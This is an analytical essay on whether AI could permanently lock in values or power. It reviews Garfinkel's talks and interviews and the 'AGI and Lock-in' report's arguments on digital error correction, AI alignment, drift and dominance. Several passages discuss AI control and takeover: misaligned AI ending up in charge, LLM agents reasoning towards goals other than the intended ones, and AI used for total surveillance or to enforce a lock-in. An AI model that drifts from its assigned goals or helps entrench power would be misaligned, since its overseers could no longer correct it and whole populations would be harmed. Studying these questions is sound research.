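# Garfinkel's doubts about the claim that AI could permanently lock in values or power

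## Garfinkel's case against the lock-in argument

The lock-in argument is one reason people give for working on artificial intelligence (AI) now. Lock-in is an event after which some important and previously undecided feature of the future is very unlikely to change. It could produce a world government that no rival could ever remove, or a moral code that machines kept enforcing long after the people who chose it had died. The argument is that people will soon decide how to build and govern very capable AI systems, and that some of those decisions will be permanent, so getting them right matters enormously. The argument is still in use. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists "authoritarian lock-in" as one of four sources of catastrophic risk, alongside loss of control over AI, misuse by rogue actors and war between great powers.

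Ben Garfinkel questioned the lock-in argument and several related ones in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk he gave in 2018 at EA Global in London. EA Global is a conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out where their money and careers will do the most good. The movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, published the transcript in February 2019. Only two paragraphs of it deal with lock-in. Garfinkel said more in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), an interview for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He has since become executive director of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

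In 2018 the Open Philanthropy Project, the movement's leading grant-maker, still gave only about 5% of its grants to work on risks from AI. But career advisers were recommending the field, and quite a few people were changing jobs to enter it. Garfinkel thought it was a good time to ask whether the original reasons for the interest in AI still held.

### Importance and leverage

Garfinkel argued from within longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most, or at least a great deal, when deciding what to do now. He began with what he called the "AI is a big deal" argument. It has three premises: the future matters most, technology is likely to make the future very different from the present, and AI stands out among the technologies that could do so. The conclusion is that working on AI is a very good way to influence the future.

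He accepted most of this. He thought it at least physically possible to build machines that can do everything humans do, perhaps much better. AI of roughly this kind is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human can. He agreed that a world with such machines would look very unlike ours, but he denied that the conclusion follows. A longtermist needs leverage, the power to push something that could go either way towards an outcome that is foreseeably good and lasts. A technology can change everything without giving anyone that power. Long-term importance, in his words, is "perhaps a necessary condition for leverage, but certainly not a sufficient one".

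Garfinkel's main illustration is an Englishman in 1780 who knows that industry is about to transform the world and wants the change to go well. Garfinkel could not think of much this man could do that would have a lasting and foreseeable benefit for people living today. He said the same of people present at the start of electricity, the steam engine, the wheel and steel.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, where the example was set in 1750 instead, Howie Lempel pressed Garfinkel on it. Garfinkel suggested that, because industrialisation decided which countries dominated the world, a reformer with views about who ought to lead could have tried to spread the technology faster to some places. Someone who thought economic growth was good in the long run could have tried to speed it up. He doubted that either would have done much. England's dominance had faded a good deal within two hundred years,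 and existing institutions may have been too hard for any individual, or even a large organisation, to change. He considered agriculture a more extreme case, because a person in 10,000 BC who foresaw all its consequences would have had no obvious way to alter them.

The example does show that an important change can offer people little leverage over the future. Readers on the EA Forum immediately questioned whether AI resembles steam in this respect. One pointed out that nobody could have got far with a triangular wheel, whereas many different kinds of AI might become powerful, and switching costs could keep an early design in place. Another said that an AI accident might kill everyone, a danger with no counterpart in the industrial revolution. The first objection bears directly on lock-in because it describes how an early choice could survive. It doesn't establish how long the choice would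 survive, or whether anyone making it could tell a good design from a bad one.

### The three cases and the lock-in passage

After setting aside the general argument, Garfinkel considered three more specific reasons for working on AI. The first was instability, in which competition over AI might raise the risk of a war or collapse that does permanent damage. He thought this plausible and badly under-researched, but noted that even a war that was mid-sized by historical standards might have little effect on the far future. The second was accidents, in which advanced systems behave in ways their designers never intended, in the extreme case derailing civilisation. He found the published case for this thin, since it rested mostly on Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky. The third was lock-in, which requires neither a war nor a malfunction, because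 AI systems could work exactly as intended and still help make the wrong values or distribution of power permanent.

Garfinkel acknowledged the case for lock-in. Some past decisions about political institutions and software standards, and some outcomes of military and economic competition, seem to have had very long-lasting effects. He mentioned the design of the US Constitution and the outcome of the Second World War. The effects of decisions about AI might last even longer. He then called this "a somewhat difficult argument to make" and gave his doubts.

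One of Garfinkel's reasons for doubt is that history has very few cases of long-term lock-in. The most prominent exceptions, he said, are choices around the major religions, some of which have lasted for thousands of years. Beyond those, he found it hard to name many that have lasted even for hundreds. His two examples in favor of lock-in were the U.S. Constitution, about 230 years old when he spoke, and the settlement of 1945, a little over 70 years old, so both are weak precedents for lock-in over thousands of years.

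Garfinkel found even fewer cases in which people could have predicted what would be good and what would be bad. This is a separate objection, which more evidence of durability would not answer. The founders of a religion may have shaped two thousand years of history without being able to foresee what their followers would do with it. If so, they had influence but not leverage, as Garfinkel defines it.

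He also doubted that anyone knows what to aim for. If one feature of the world stays fixed while everything around it changes dramatically, it is "really hard to guess" what would turn out well. This objection is strongest against people who want to lock in something good, since those who only want to prevent a bad lock-in and keep the choice open for later generations need to know less.

An early response on the forum LessWrong, *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"*, objected that these points amount to a fairly general case against trying to affect the far future at all. It argued that the size of the stakes roughly makes up for uncertainty about the direction of one's influence, so it is often still worth guessing. Suppose an action has a chance *p* of improving the future by an amount *V*, and otherwise worsens it by the same amount. Its expected value is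 (2*p* − 1)*V*. At *p* = 0.51 this is 2% of *V*, which may be enormous, but at *p* = 0.5 it is zero, however large *V* is. The argument therefore works only if we have at least some inkling of the direction of our influence, and Garfinkel did not say whether he thought we do.

His last doubt was about timing. He thought it "probably not that likely" that anyone would make truly irreversible decisions about AI soon, even if progress was quite rapid, though he said others might well disagree. In the talk itself, he presented this as a general feeling and gave no argument for it.

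An audience member objected that the comparison with 1780 does not hold because AI, unlike a steam engine, solves problems. Garfinkel replied that the strongest intuition on that side is that people might hand more and more responsibility to machines until the machines were in some sense in control and nobody could back out. He found this "probably fairly plausible" over a very long time span, but did not expect it any time soon unless things went quite wrong or took a surprising course. If the handover took a thousand years, he was not optimistic that people working today could do much about how it turned out. He also said that he was not very confident about any of this.

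Garfinkel thus grants that AI could bring about the kind of irreversible change the lock-in argument needs, which is a large concession. His objection is about speed, but the thousand years are a supposition, and he gave no estimate of how long a handover would take. Later in the same session, someone brought up Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher who compares worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Garfinkel was not convinced by arguments that advanced AI is too far off to worry about, because nobody can be confident about when it will arrive. This is consistent with his objection, since advanced AI could arrive early and the handover could still be slow.

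### What the 2020 interview added

The interview came out on 9 July 2020. Lempel and Garfinkel had first recorded it nine months earlier and later redid some parts, according to a comment on Garfinkel's July 2020 question-and-answer thread on the EA Forum, *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*.

Garfinkel told Lempel that states typically have "some sort of half-life". The half-life of a group of institutions is the time after which half of them would be expected to have ended. His example was Egypt, a dominant power for thousands of years whose ancient culture now has little visible influence on the world. He put no number on the half-life, but if institutions end at a steady rate with half-life *h*, the share still standing after *t* years is (1/2) raised to the power *t*/*h*. With a half-life of 300 years, chosen purely for illustration, about one institution in a thousand would survive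 after 3,000 years and about one in a million after 6,000. Under this model, permanence would require something to bring the rate of ending close to zero, and evidence from past institutions can't establish whether AI would do that.

He found even less evidence of lasting lock-in in technology. Microsoft Windows, with its particular features and security flaws, had stayed dominant for some decades, which suggests that early choices can persist. But he knew of no clear case in which a design decision that could have gone either way had lasted for a really long time.

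Lempel asked whether institutions that last keep serving their founders' purposes. Garfinkel saw a good deal of value drift, meaning unintended change over time in what a person, an AI system or an institution aims at, but thought some of the original intent usually survived. He supposed that the American founders would be horrified by much of the present system, perhaps including the power of the executive branch, but would recognise the separation of powers they had intended. People today interpret Confucianism quite differently from its first followers, yet he guessed that Confucius would find some aspects of Chinese society closer to his hopes than if the philosophy had never caught on. A name or a text may therefore survive for centuries with only part of its original aim, so an argument about locking in values has to show that the aim itself would persist.

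The charge of vagueness also belongs to the interview. When Lempel asked what exactly AI might lock in, Garfinkel answered that it was "a little bit ambiguous" and sketched two broad categories:

- *Laws, institutions and norms for governing AI.* States might agree on rules for military AI, or a country might set up a body with authority over machine learning, and the arrangement might persist.
- *Design choices.* Developers might settle on one method of building or testing systems, or on one set of minimum safety standards, and never revisit it.

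He admitted he was vague about what the second would look like. He was also "not very confident" that many things of either kind could go one way or the other, lock in, and matter for a very long time. He found worries about lock-in nebulous compared with worries about war, which anyone can picture. He thought much of their appeal came from history. The industrial revolution went along with higher living standards and more democracy, but agriculture seems to have brought more hierarchy, slavery and disease, which hardly anyone could have predicted. A person who knows this may reasonably suspect that the next great change will also go badly, without being able to say how.

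When pressed for something more concrete, Garfinkel named two possibilities. If machines can do nearly all work, most people will have no labour to bargain with, which may be bad for their incomes and political representation. Societies will also face ethical decisions about AI, perhaps including what moral status the systems have, and may decide wrongly.

In the interview, Garfinkel also gave the best argument for lock-in. Once AI systems can do everything people do, he said, people will to some extent be writing their values and institutions into software and stepping back from running things themselves. What they put into code "could be a lot more stable and a lot harder to change" than a traditional institution or an ordinary piece of technology, so the half-lives of past states might be a poor guide. Garfinkel did not develop this argument. He returned immediately to timing, saying he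 was "a lot more unsure" that anything done today would lock in if the move to software is gradual or takes very long. At least one reader of his earlier talk had been unconvinced by the idea, remarking that AGI would lock in values no more than human brains already do. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) examines how firmly software could hold an institution's aims.

Elsewhere in the conversation he explained why starting early can be useless. An ancient Greek who noticed that certain eels give electric shocks could have done nothing for nineteenth-century electrification. He allowed that early work also has advantages, because fewer people are doing it and the issue is not yet a political fight.

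### Five questions

Garfinkel's doubts amount to five questions. He never put them in order, and a reply can answer one without answering the others.

1. **What would lock in?** An answer has to name the feature of the world that stops changing. A treaty, a technical standard, a ruling group and a set of moral values differ greatly in how they might last and in how much it matters if they do.
2. **Could it last?** This asks only about possibility. Is there some way for an institution or a set of values to escape the half-life that earlier ones had?
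3. **Is it likely?** Something may be possible and still never happen, because nobody wants it, or because rivals prevent it.
4. **How soon?** A lock-in a thousand years away gives people now very little to do, on Garfinkel's view, even if it is certain to come.
5. **Could anyone steer it?** The outcome must be contingent, that is, able to turn out differently depending on earlier choices, and people must be able to tell beforehand which choices are better.

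An engineer or a physicist might hope to settle the second question. The Englishman of 1780 illustrates the fifth question. Industry soon transformed the world, and the effects lasted a long time, but he still had no leverage.

### Where this left Garfinkel

Despite these doubts, Garfinkel did not advise against working on AI. He told his audience in 2018 that his concerns were not meant to be decisive and that they applied to the published arguments, since many people in the field had reasons they had never written down. He knew of no cause that offered high assurance of long-term impact, though people could at least roughly estimate the minimum usefulness of work on nuclear war and pandemics, which they could not do for AI. He still considered AI safety and governance "head and shoulders above most areas" because there were plausible ways to make a difference. The field was also small,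 with probably fewer than a hundred people working on it with the very long term in mind. When a questioner asked for comparisons, he said AI was "probably or possibly still the most promising area".

Garfinkel has returned to the subject several times. In the July 2020 forum thread he still rated AI a high priority, and he was somewhat more open to lasting change than he had been in the interview. He wrote that some shifts in values, institutions or ideas might endure, and that if so, it was at least conceivable that influencing them mattered more than preventing catastrophes. He also gave competition between societies as a reason early farmers could not have steered history. The more gradual AI progress was, the more weight he gave to "bad attractor states", bad conditions that the world slides into and stays in, relative to failures of AI safety. But he suspected these states would be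 harder to do anything about, because avoiding some of them might take stable international institutions far stronger than any that have existed.

In *Is democracy a fad?* (February 2021), Garfinkel predicted that dictatorship would more likely than not become the standard form of government again. He argued that industrialisation may have helped democracy to spread, and that automation could undo this by making labour less valuable and giving elites less reason to share power. This partly answers the first question, since it identifies what is at risk. But it describes a drift under economic pressure, with no single decision that fixes the result.

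His fullest later statement on lock-in dates from May 2023, when Fin Moorhouse and Luca Righetti interviewed him for Hear This Idea's *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance*. He said that whatever people lock in has to be "very stable", and that a long delay is not enough. If people in the Neolithic had somehow agreed not to farm for five thousand years, someone would have started planting once the agreement broke down, and agriculture would still have spread. An international agreement to hold back some profitable but harmful use of AI has the same weakness, because it must in effect hold for ever. He said this would be difficult, though not quite hopeless.

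His ranking of the risks follows from his idea of leverage. He put the chance that automation would be bad for democracy above 10%, and the chance of a catastrophe from unsafe AI only in the low to middle single digits. Yet he thought people concerned with the long term should prioritise safety. He could describe how the future might settle into one of two stable conditions, depending on whether researchers learn to recognise and control dangerous systems before companies release them. More research or slower releases could affect which one results. He had no comparably clear account of how anyone could stop the decline of democracy.

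## Whether advanced AI could make institutions last for millions of years

Garfinkel's historical objection rests on institutions run by humans, and in 2021 the published case that software could make institutions far more durable was still thin. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), Holden Karnofsky called his own treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and referred readers to informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel, who had worked on the question at Open Philanthropy. Riedel's *Value lock-in notes* (2021) discuss whether an AGI with stable goals could lock in those goals permanently. *AGI and Lock-in* (October 2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Riedel and Carl Shulman, includes parts of an unfinished report that Riedel began at Open Philanthropy.

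Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it technologically feasible to build institutions that pursue any of a wide variety of values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They discuss only briefly whether anyone would want to build such institutions. They assume AI of roughly human ability, since they don't think superintelligence matters to the argument. They also allow that the stabilising technology might take time to develop after AGI arrives.

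### What counts as lock-in

Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* used "lock-in" for a situation in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues object that this makes lock-in depend on who has the power to make a change, which is often hard to say. For example, it is unclear whether a constitution is almost impossible to change if an AI guardian has the power to repeal it but was built never to want to.

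Their own definition uses probability instead. An important feature of the long-term future locks in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer outcomes still having a real chance. The probabilities are those an extremely well-informed observer would give after watching millions of civilisations like ours, though even this observer would have to treat the weather and the DNA of future people as random. The guarded constitution has locked in by this test, and human extinction is also a lock-in event.

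They are especially concerned about global value lock-in. Before it happens, powerful actors might come to hold many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt a value from outside it. Lock-in need not last forever, and their definition includes cases that last at least millions of years and substantially affect how good the future is.

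*What is lock-in?*, a survey by Formation Research, a group that studies the risks of lock-in, collects several other definitions. Riedel's 2021 definition required a single AGI decision-maker with unchanging values at the top of the world order. The 2022 definition drops both the AI and the single ruler, so it leaves open whether lock-in needs either. Formation Research's own definition covers any feature that stays the same, within reasonable error bounds, over a long interval, such as the Great Wall of China.

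This difference affects which of Garfinkel's historical cases count as lock-in. A religion that has lasted two thousand years passes the Formation Research test, but it meets the 2022 definition only if a very well-informed observer could at some point have predicted that it would last. Garfinkel's best cases may have lasted by luck, in which case lock-in under the 2022 definition has been even rarer than he thought.

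The definition only partly answers his complaint that the idea is vague. Finnveden and colleagues give examples of what an institution might preserve, including democratic decision-making, a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction and reverence for a particular religion. But their argument applies equally to all of these and does not predict which one people would choose. They also concede that their definition does not distinguish a rash decision from the settled view of a society that has thought for a long time and is still open to changing its mind.

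### Storing values without loss

To keep its aims for a million years, an institution needs an exact record of them, and writing is a poor way to make one. The people who wrote the Bible, for example, recorded too little of what they believed for anyone now to establish what they would have thought about a moral problem that a new technology raises. Finnveden and colleagues expect AGI to make it possible to store whole minds. If people learn to run a detailed software copy of a human brain (whole-brain emulation), later generations could put new questions to an institution's founders. Failing that, an AI system could discuss difficult cases with the founders at length and then serve as the record. Garfinkel had guessed that the American founders would recognise only part of their intentions in today's system, but with stored minds people could at least find out what the founders would have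 said.

Digital storage can keep such a record intact because computers can correct errors as they arise. The simplest method is to store each bit several times and regularly reset every copy to the majority value. In the EA Forum discussion of *AGI and Lock-In*, the economist Philip Trammell asked how much extra storage this would take over a billion years. Finnveden worked out an answer from an error rate for ordinary computer memory, about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit per day, assuming one reset a day:

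- A bit stored once has only a 0.4% chance of surviving a billion years unchanged.
- With three copies of each bit, an error becomes permanent only if two copies flip on the same day, which has a probability of about 3 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)². A petabyte, or about eight thousand trillion bits, would still pick up a million or so errors.
- With five copies, three have to flip on the same day. The whole petabyte then has about a 99.99% chance of surviving without a single error.

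An earthquake could still destroy the machine, so Finnveden added five such stores in different places. Finnveden assumed that each has a 0.1% chance of being destroyed on any given day and that the institution replaces a lost one within a day. The chance that at least one store is working at all times is then about 99.96%. The whole arrangement needs 25 times the original storage.

Trammell pointed out that using 96% of its storage for spare copies could handicap a civilisation competing with others. Finnveden replied that only a few crucial files would need this much protection. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent and that a working civilisation keeps replacing old hardware. Given those assumptions, this is the best-supported step in the argument. Protecting computation as well as storage takes more resources, but the requirement grows only slightly faster than the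 task. When computers repeat steps and compare results, a task of *w* operations needs on the order of *w* log *w* operations.

### Keeping AI systems true to the values

Storing a set of values is of little use unless something acts on them. The institution would need AI systems that share its goals, which means solving the alignment problem. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that nobody had done so, but they argue that solving an easier version would be enough. The systems would need only human-level ability, and they would not have to match unaligned rivals for speed or cost, because a dominant institution could ban the rivals. Their goals would often need to match the institution's only roughly, since a system that enforces a weapons ban can misjudge some borderline cases and still stop every serious violation. Finnveden and colleagues also think AI could eventually be more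 dependable than human officials. It need not have competing desires for status or survival, and its makers could test it in many simulated situations and perhaps learn to read its reasoning directly.

This argument is somewhat circular because it appeals to dominance. An institution can rely on slow and expensive alignment methods only if it already controls its rivals, but it would need aligned AI to gain that control. An agreement among the great powers would avoid this circularity. If people fail to solve alignment in time, the authors expect misaligned AI to end up in charge, rather than a return to the ordinary rise and fall of states.

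Even a well-aligned system's goals might drift. Error correction ensures that a program runs as written, but a program that runs correctly may still change its goals because of something it learns. An AI system has to keep learning to act competently, and as it learns, the concepts used to express its goals may change in meaning. Finnveden remarked in the forum discussion that if a system kept its goals in a separate file, protecting that file would largely solve the problem. But human values seem to be a mixture of many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and AGI may be similar.

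The safeguards the authors propose rely mostly on copying software and restoring it to an earlier state. For a major decision, the institution could start fresh copies of its original AI system, brief them differently and let them debate. It could frequently reset the systems that do routine work, and use less experienced copies to supervise those that must learn a great deal. It could also continually test its systems and inspect their reasoning for signs of disloyalty. Some of this might be seriously wrong if the systems have moral status, as the authors point out, but that would not stop an unscrupulous institution.

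Majority votes among independent systems deal well with random drift, because the systems are unlikely to drift in the same direction, but they can't correct an error that every copy shares. The computer engineer Wei Dai made this objection in the forum discussion in October 2022. He imagined a civilisation devoted to maximising pleasure, in which an AI system discovers an argument for a more efficient way of producing it. The argument is wrong, but it exploits a reasoning flaw widespread among the civilisation's AI systems, so they start pursuing something else without noticing. Dai did not know how anyone could design a filter to block all such reasoning.

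Finnveden broadly agreed that a civilisation that keeps thinking about its values runs this risk, although he guessed that a competent and open-minded one would probably get things right. He wrote that an institution could avoid the risk by being "unreasonably conservative". Most of its systems would stick to narrow jobs, a few would work on engineering, and none would do anything resembling philosophy, though he said this seemed like a bad idea. Dai answered that if the only workable method sacrificed 99% of the universe's potential value, knowing that would be more important than knowing the method was feasible. He also questioned whether an institution could halt philosophy and carry on with technology, since using a new technology safely often raises philosophical questions.

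Dai accepted that lock-in is feasible for those willing to make extreme sacrifices, so his objection does not rule out institutions lasting millions of years. An institution could stay on Earth and halt both philosophical and technological change. His objection is a more serious problem for the claim about trillions of years. To outlive the Earth, an institution has to travel into space, which takes technological progress, and if Dai is right, that progress brings back the kind of reasoning the institution was trying to avoid.

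AI agents built on language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, may have a related weakness. In the discussion of *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one contributor argues that such an agent could be quite wrong about its main goal. Because developers keep reminding it of its current task, it treats that task, such as solving a coding problem, as its purpose until it finds reasons to think its purpose is something else. A reset would erase that conclusion, but a fresh copy might reason its way back to it. The argument is not backed by an experiment, and no AI system has existed long enough for anyone to measure drift over even a century.

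### Surviving disasters and rivals

An institution that stayed faithful to its values could still be destroyed by something outside it, though natural disasters look manageable for an AI civilisation. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate that the existential risk from natural causes is about one in 10,000 this century. If that rate stayed constant, the chance of surviving a million years, or 10,000 centuries, would be (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%, so natural risks alone might well end humanity as it now lives. An AI civilisation should do better because biological diseases could not infect it, it could keep copies of everything it needs all over the planet, and it could use nuclear power or stored energy during the dark years after a large asteroid impact or volcanic eruption. On Earth, the eventual limit is the Sun, which will probably kill all complex life within one to two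 billion years.

Human rivals are a harder problem. The authors assume a dominant institution that has uncontested military and economic power over the world, tries to keep it, and can build as many stably aligned AI systems as it likes. It would not need workers or soldiers who might desert it, and at the extreme it could assign an AI system to watch each person. The authors estimate that in 2022, renting hardware at least about as powerful as a human brain cost around $10 an hour. Doing so for eight billion people would have cost roughly $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. But the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, and they expect AGI to make the world much richer. They also think far less surveillance would probably be enough, provided it stopped people from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power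 or escaping into space.

They are most uncertain about cybersecurity, because a world with a single centre of power might fall to an attack that a decentralised one would survive. Copies in distant places protect an institution against earthquakes but may all have the same security flaw. The institution might also have to forbid any AI more capable than its own, since its systems might not understand what a more capable one was doing. An alien civilisation could be stronger than the institution when the two first met, though the best models they know of suggest this is billions of years away.

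This step depends mostly on the assumption that one power is dominant. In the forum discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, one of its authors agreed that competition among several powers could prevent lock-in in practice.

### Why earlier institutions ended

Finnveden and colleagues also discuss four reasons why states have been unstable in the past. This discussion is their most direct answer to the record of short-lived institutions that Garfinkel described.

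Foreign intervention brought down many states. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years because Germany lost a war, and Spanish invaders and their local allies conquered the Aztec empire after about a century. A world government would have no foreign enemies. It would also largely end competition between societies, which Garfinkel himself blamed for early farmers' inability to steer history.

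Ageing and death force every regime's leaders to hand over power, and their successors may want something different. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. AI systems do not age, and an institution can keep copies of them in case of accidents or assassinations. But it is uncertain how much this would help an institution last. According to an analysis by Anders Sandberg, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing, so most dictators must lose power for other reasons.

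New technology can favour new values. Farming probably made people more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Such shifts would end once people had invented every major technology. The authors argue that even before then, a dominant institution would be too far ahead for a rival to overtake it just because the rival's values better suited a new invention.

Rebellions often succeed because soldiers or officials join in or stand aside. If loyal AI systems did those jobs, a ruler would no longer depend on supporters who might change sides, and any rebels would face overwhelming force.

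Loyal machines alone could therefore solve the problems of succession and disloyal supporters, but removing foreign enemies and making new technology harmless would also require world dominance. The authors do not claim that their list is complete, so an institution that escaped all four dangers might still fall to something else.

### What past half-lives can and cannot rule out

Suppose, again only for illustration, that institutions have a half-life of 200 years, which means a yearly risk of ending of about 0.35%. About 3% of them would last 1,000 years. The share lasting a million years would be (1/2)^5,000, a decimal with about 1,500 zeros before the first nonzero digit. For an institution to have even odds of lasting that long, its yearly risk would have to be 5,000 times lower, or about one in 1.4 million.

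Making institutions somewhat more durable would not be enough for them to last millions of years. Even with a half-life ten times as long, an institution would have only about a 1 in 10^150 chance of surviving for a million years.

All this assumes that future institutions will be of the same kind as past ones. Suppose instead that we give a 10% credence to the idea that some AI-based institution belongs to a new kind, with almost no risk of ending, and 90% to the idea that it is an ordinary one. Its chance of lasting a million years is then

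0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (1/2)⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10%.

The possibility that the institution is ordinary adds practically nothing to the probability that it lasts millions of years, whether the historical half-life is 200 years or 2,000. That probability depends almost entirely on the credence that the institution is of a new kind. If the institution did last 1,000 years, that credence should rise from 10% to about 78%, since an ordinary institution with a 200-year half-life would have had only a 3% chance of lasting that long.

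The dispute is therefore about whether AI creates a new kind of case. History gives a reason for caution, because people have often believed that their own regime was the exception. Direct testing won't settle the matter soon. By a common rule of thumb, *n* years of observation without a failure give 95% confidence that the yearly risk is below 3/*n*. Showing that the risk is below one in 1.4 million would take more than four million years of observation. Simulating many copies at once might supply those years, but only if the copies fail independently, and Dai worries that they would all fail together.

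To Finnveden and colleagues, the arguments about storage and defence seem "solid", while those about alignment and drift seem somewhat less certain. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they cannot show that they have ruled out every source of drift. They are especially confident that an institution could last millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by stagnating completely. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think it is more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and they think the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%.

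These are probabilities that such a society is possible. The calculation above uses the probability that an institution people have actually built achieves lasting stability, which should be lower. Someone who thinks lasting stability is 50% likely to be feasible, and that a real institution would have a 20% chance of achieving it if so, would get the 10% in the example.

The claim that an institution could defend itself for millions of years also depends on a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreeing to set it up and give it the means to do so. States have never agreed to anything of the kind. In 2023 Garfinkel doubted that they could keep even a narrower agreement about AI in force forever. This agreement would have to last for a much shorter time, only until the institution was strong enough to manage without them, but states would have to give up far more because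 they could not take their power back afterwards.

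## Whether lock-in is likely, and how soon

In the July 2020 question-and-answer thread on the EA Forum, a reader told Garfinkel that his comparison with farming and industry depended on AI progress being slow. The reader argued that if the first AGI became more powerful than the rest of the world, anyone who had influenced its design would have a huge effect on the future. Garfinkel agreed, and he explained when he would expect lock-in more fully than he did in the talk or the interview.

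Garfinkel attributed the spread of farming to what international relations scholars call anarchy, in which many political communities have different interests and little power to coerce one another or make credible promises. Under anarchy, some group will eventually adopt any new practice that gives it an edge, and its neighbours must then follow or lose influence. Some evidence suggests that people often preferred hunting and gathering, but farming communities would have displaced any that refused to farm. He therefore considered the spread of farming close to inevitable. Norms and institutions also drifted even without much competition, especially before the invention of writing.

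Garfinkel saw two ways AI could be different. If progress is sudden and happens mostly in one place, one community could become much stronger than all the others, which would make the world less anarchic. People might also eventually withdraw almost completely from decision-making, and values and institutions might then be more stable, especially in a world without serious rivals. A group with disproportionate influence over the AI systems at that point could have "a ton of influence over the long-run future".

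The reader suggested that a lead of a few months might be enough for one group to pull ahead. Garfinkel expected people to automate the management of AI systems gradually, and thought that the smoother progress was, the harder it was to see how one group could get far ahead. He wasn't sure how abrupt progress would have to be for that to happen. His view that lock-in was not close therefore relied on his expectation that progress would be smooth, and he had no separate argument that a few months' lead would be too short.

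In a short post on the same forum, where he writes as bgarfinkel, he concluded that as long as competition is strong or random drift is substantial, "no generation ever really gets to choose the future". He thought AI might offer a rare chance to coordinate and lock some things in, but that people could miss it even if AI systems do roughly what their users intend. His example was the Baruch Plan for international control of nuclear weapons, which failed for political rather than technical reasons.

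### Why lock-in might come eventually

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are more open to stability arising without much effort. In *AGI and Lock-In* they suggest that values might settle by default once people stopped ageing, had invented every major technology and could easily align AI with any goal, provided that AI systems with different goals were equally good at gaining power. But they don't claim that lock-in is likely, and they accept that almost nobody may want to build an institution whose goal its founders could never change.

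Their main argument about likelihood is that a society with a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state will almost certainly enter one eventually. Karnofsky made a similar point in 2021. A society that rejects lock-in can keep reconsidering, but a few years under a government that wants lock-in could make it last indefinitely.

Many kinds of people might want lock-in. Some past dictators seem to have sought lasting influence, but a libertarian group might want permanent limits on interference with individuals. People unsure what the future should look like might want to guarantee that later generations can decide under good conditions. Many groups might agree that nobody should ever use a weapon capable of destroying civilisation. Finnveden and colleagues expect that a society with AGI could be rich enough to afford stability, and they think disagreement between the parties is a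 much larger obstacle than cost.

AI might also help when two states fail to reach a mutually beneficial deal because neither trusts the other to keep it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest, speculatively, that the states could jointly design AI systems to pursue a compromise and give those systems enough military power to enforce it. This would remove one of the causes of anarchy that Garfinkel described, the inability to make credible promises. Before arming the systems, each state would have to satisfy itself that they had no hidden loyalty to the other side.

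An institution also wouldn't have to be perfectly stable from the start. A dominant group could first make it stable enough to last a few decades, then use that time to extend its expected life to a few centuries. Meanwhile, the group could learn how to build more stable AI and decide more exactly what it wanted to preserve, so lock-in might have no particular date. This weakens Garfinkel's doubt that anyone would make truly irreversible decisions soon, because the early steps could be reversible and still make the later ones more likely. The early steps would also be hard to recognise, since at the time they would look like a government's ordinary attempts to keep power.

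Finnveden and colleagues also give rulers a selfish reason to begin pursuing lock-in soon after AGI arrives. AGI could think much faster than people, which would speed up technological progress and the social processes that lead to wars and shifts in power. So even rulers who wanted only to stay safe and in office for the rest of their lives might need a far more stable society than they would otherwise get. Once they had set up central enforcement of treaties, say, or constant vetting of important AI systems, making society more stable still might take little extra effort, although the authors admit that it could also get harder. But rival rulers would have the same motive, and each might try to prevent the others from becoming secure.

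### What a yearly chance implies

If the chance of entering a lasting stable state is *p* each year, the chance of entering one within *t* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*. The yearly chances below are illustrative, since nobody has a good way to estimate the real chance.

| Yearly chance | Within 50 years | Within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 63% |
| 1% | 39% | over 99.9% |

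If the chance of lock-in is 0.1% a year, it is more likely than not to happen within a millennium but unlikely to happen within the lifetime of most people now working on AI. So someone could accept everything Finnveden and colleagues say about "eventually" and still agree with Garfinkel that lock-in probably won't happen soon. The yearly chance would have to be around 1% or more for lock-in to be a substantial possibility within 50 years, and nothing in the argument supports that figure over the others.

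Even the claim that lock-in will happen eventually requires that its yearly chance not fall too quickly. If the chance starts at 0.1% and halves every century, the probability that lock-in ever happens is only about 18%. Finnveden and colleagues answer that if the stable states possible today ever became permanently very unlikely, something must already have stabilised the world to some extent. They may be right, but the stable feature might be just a lasting balance of power that stops anyone from taking over, which is much less than the global value lock-in that most concerns them.

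The states also have to be as stable as the argument supposes. If the world enters them at a rate of 0.1% a year but they end at a rate of 0.35% a year, as institutions with a half-life of 200 years do, the world will keep leaving them and will spend about 22% of its time in them in the long run.

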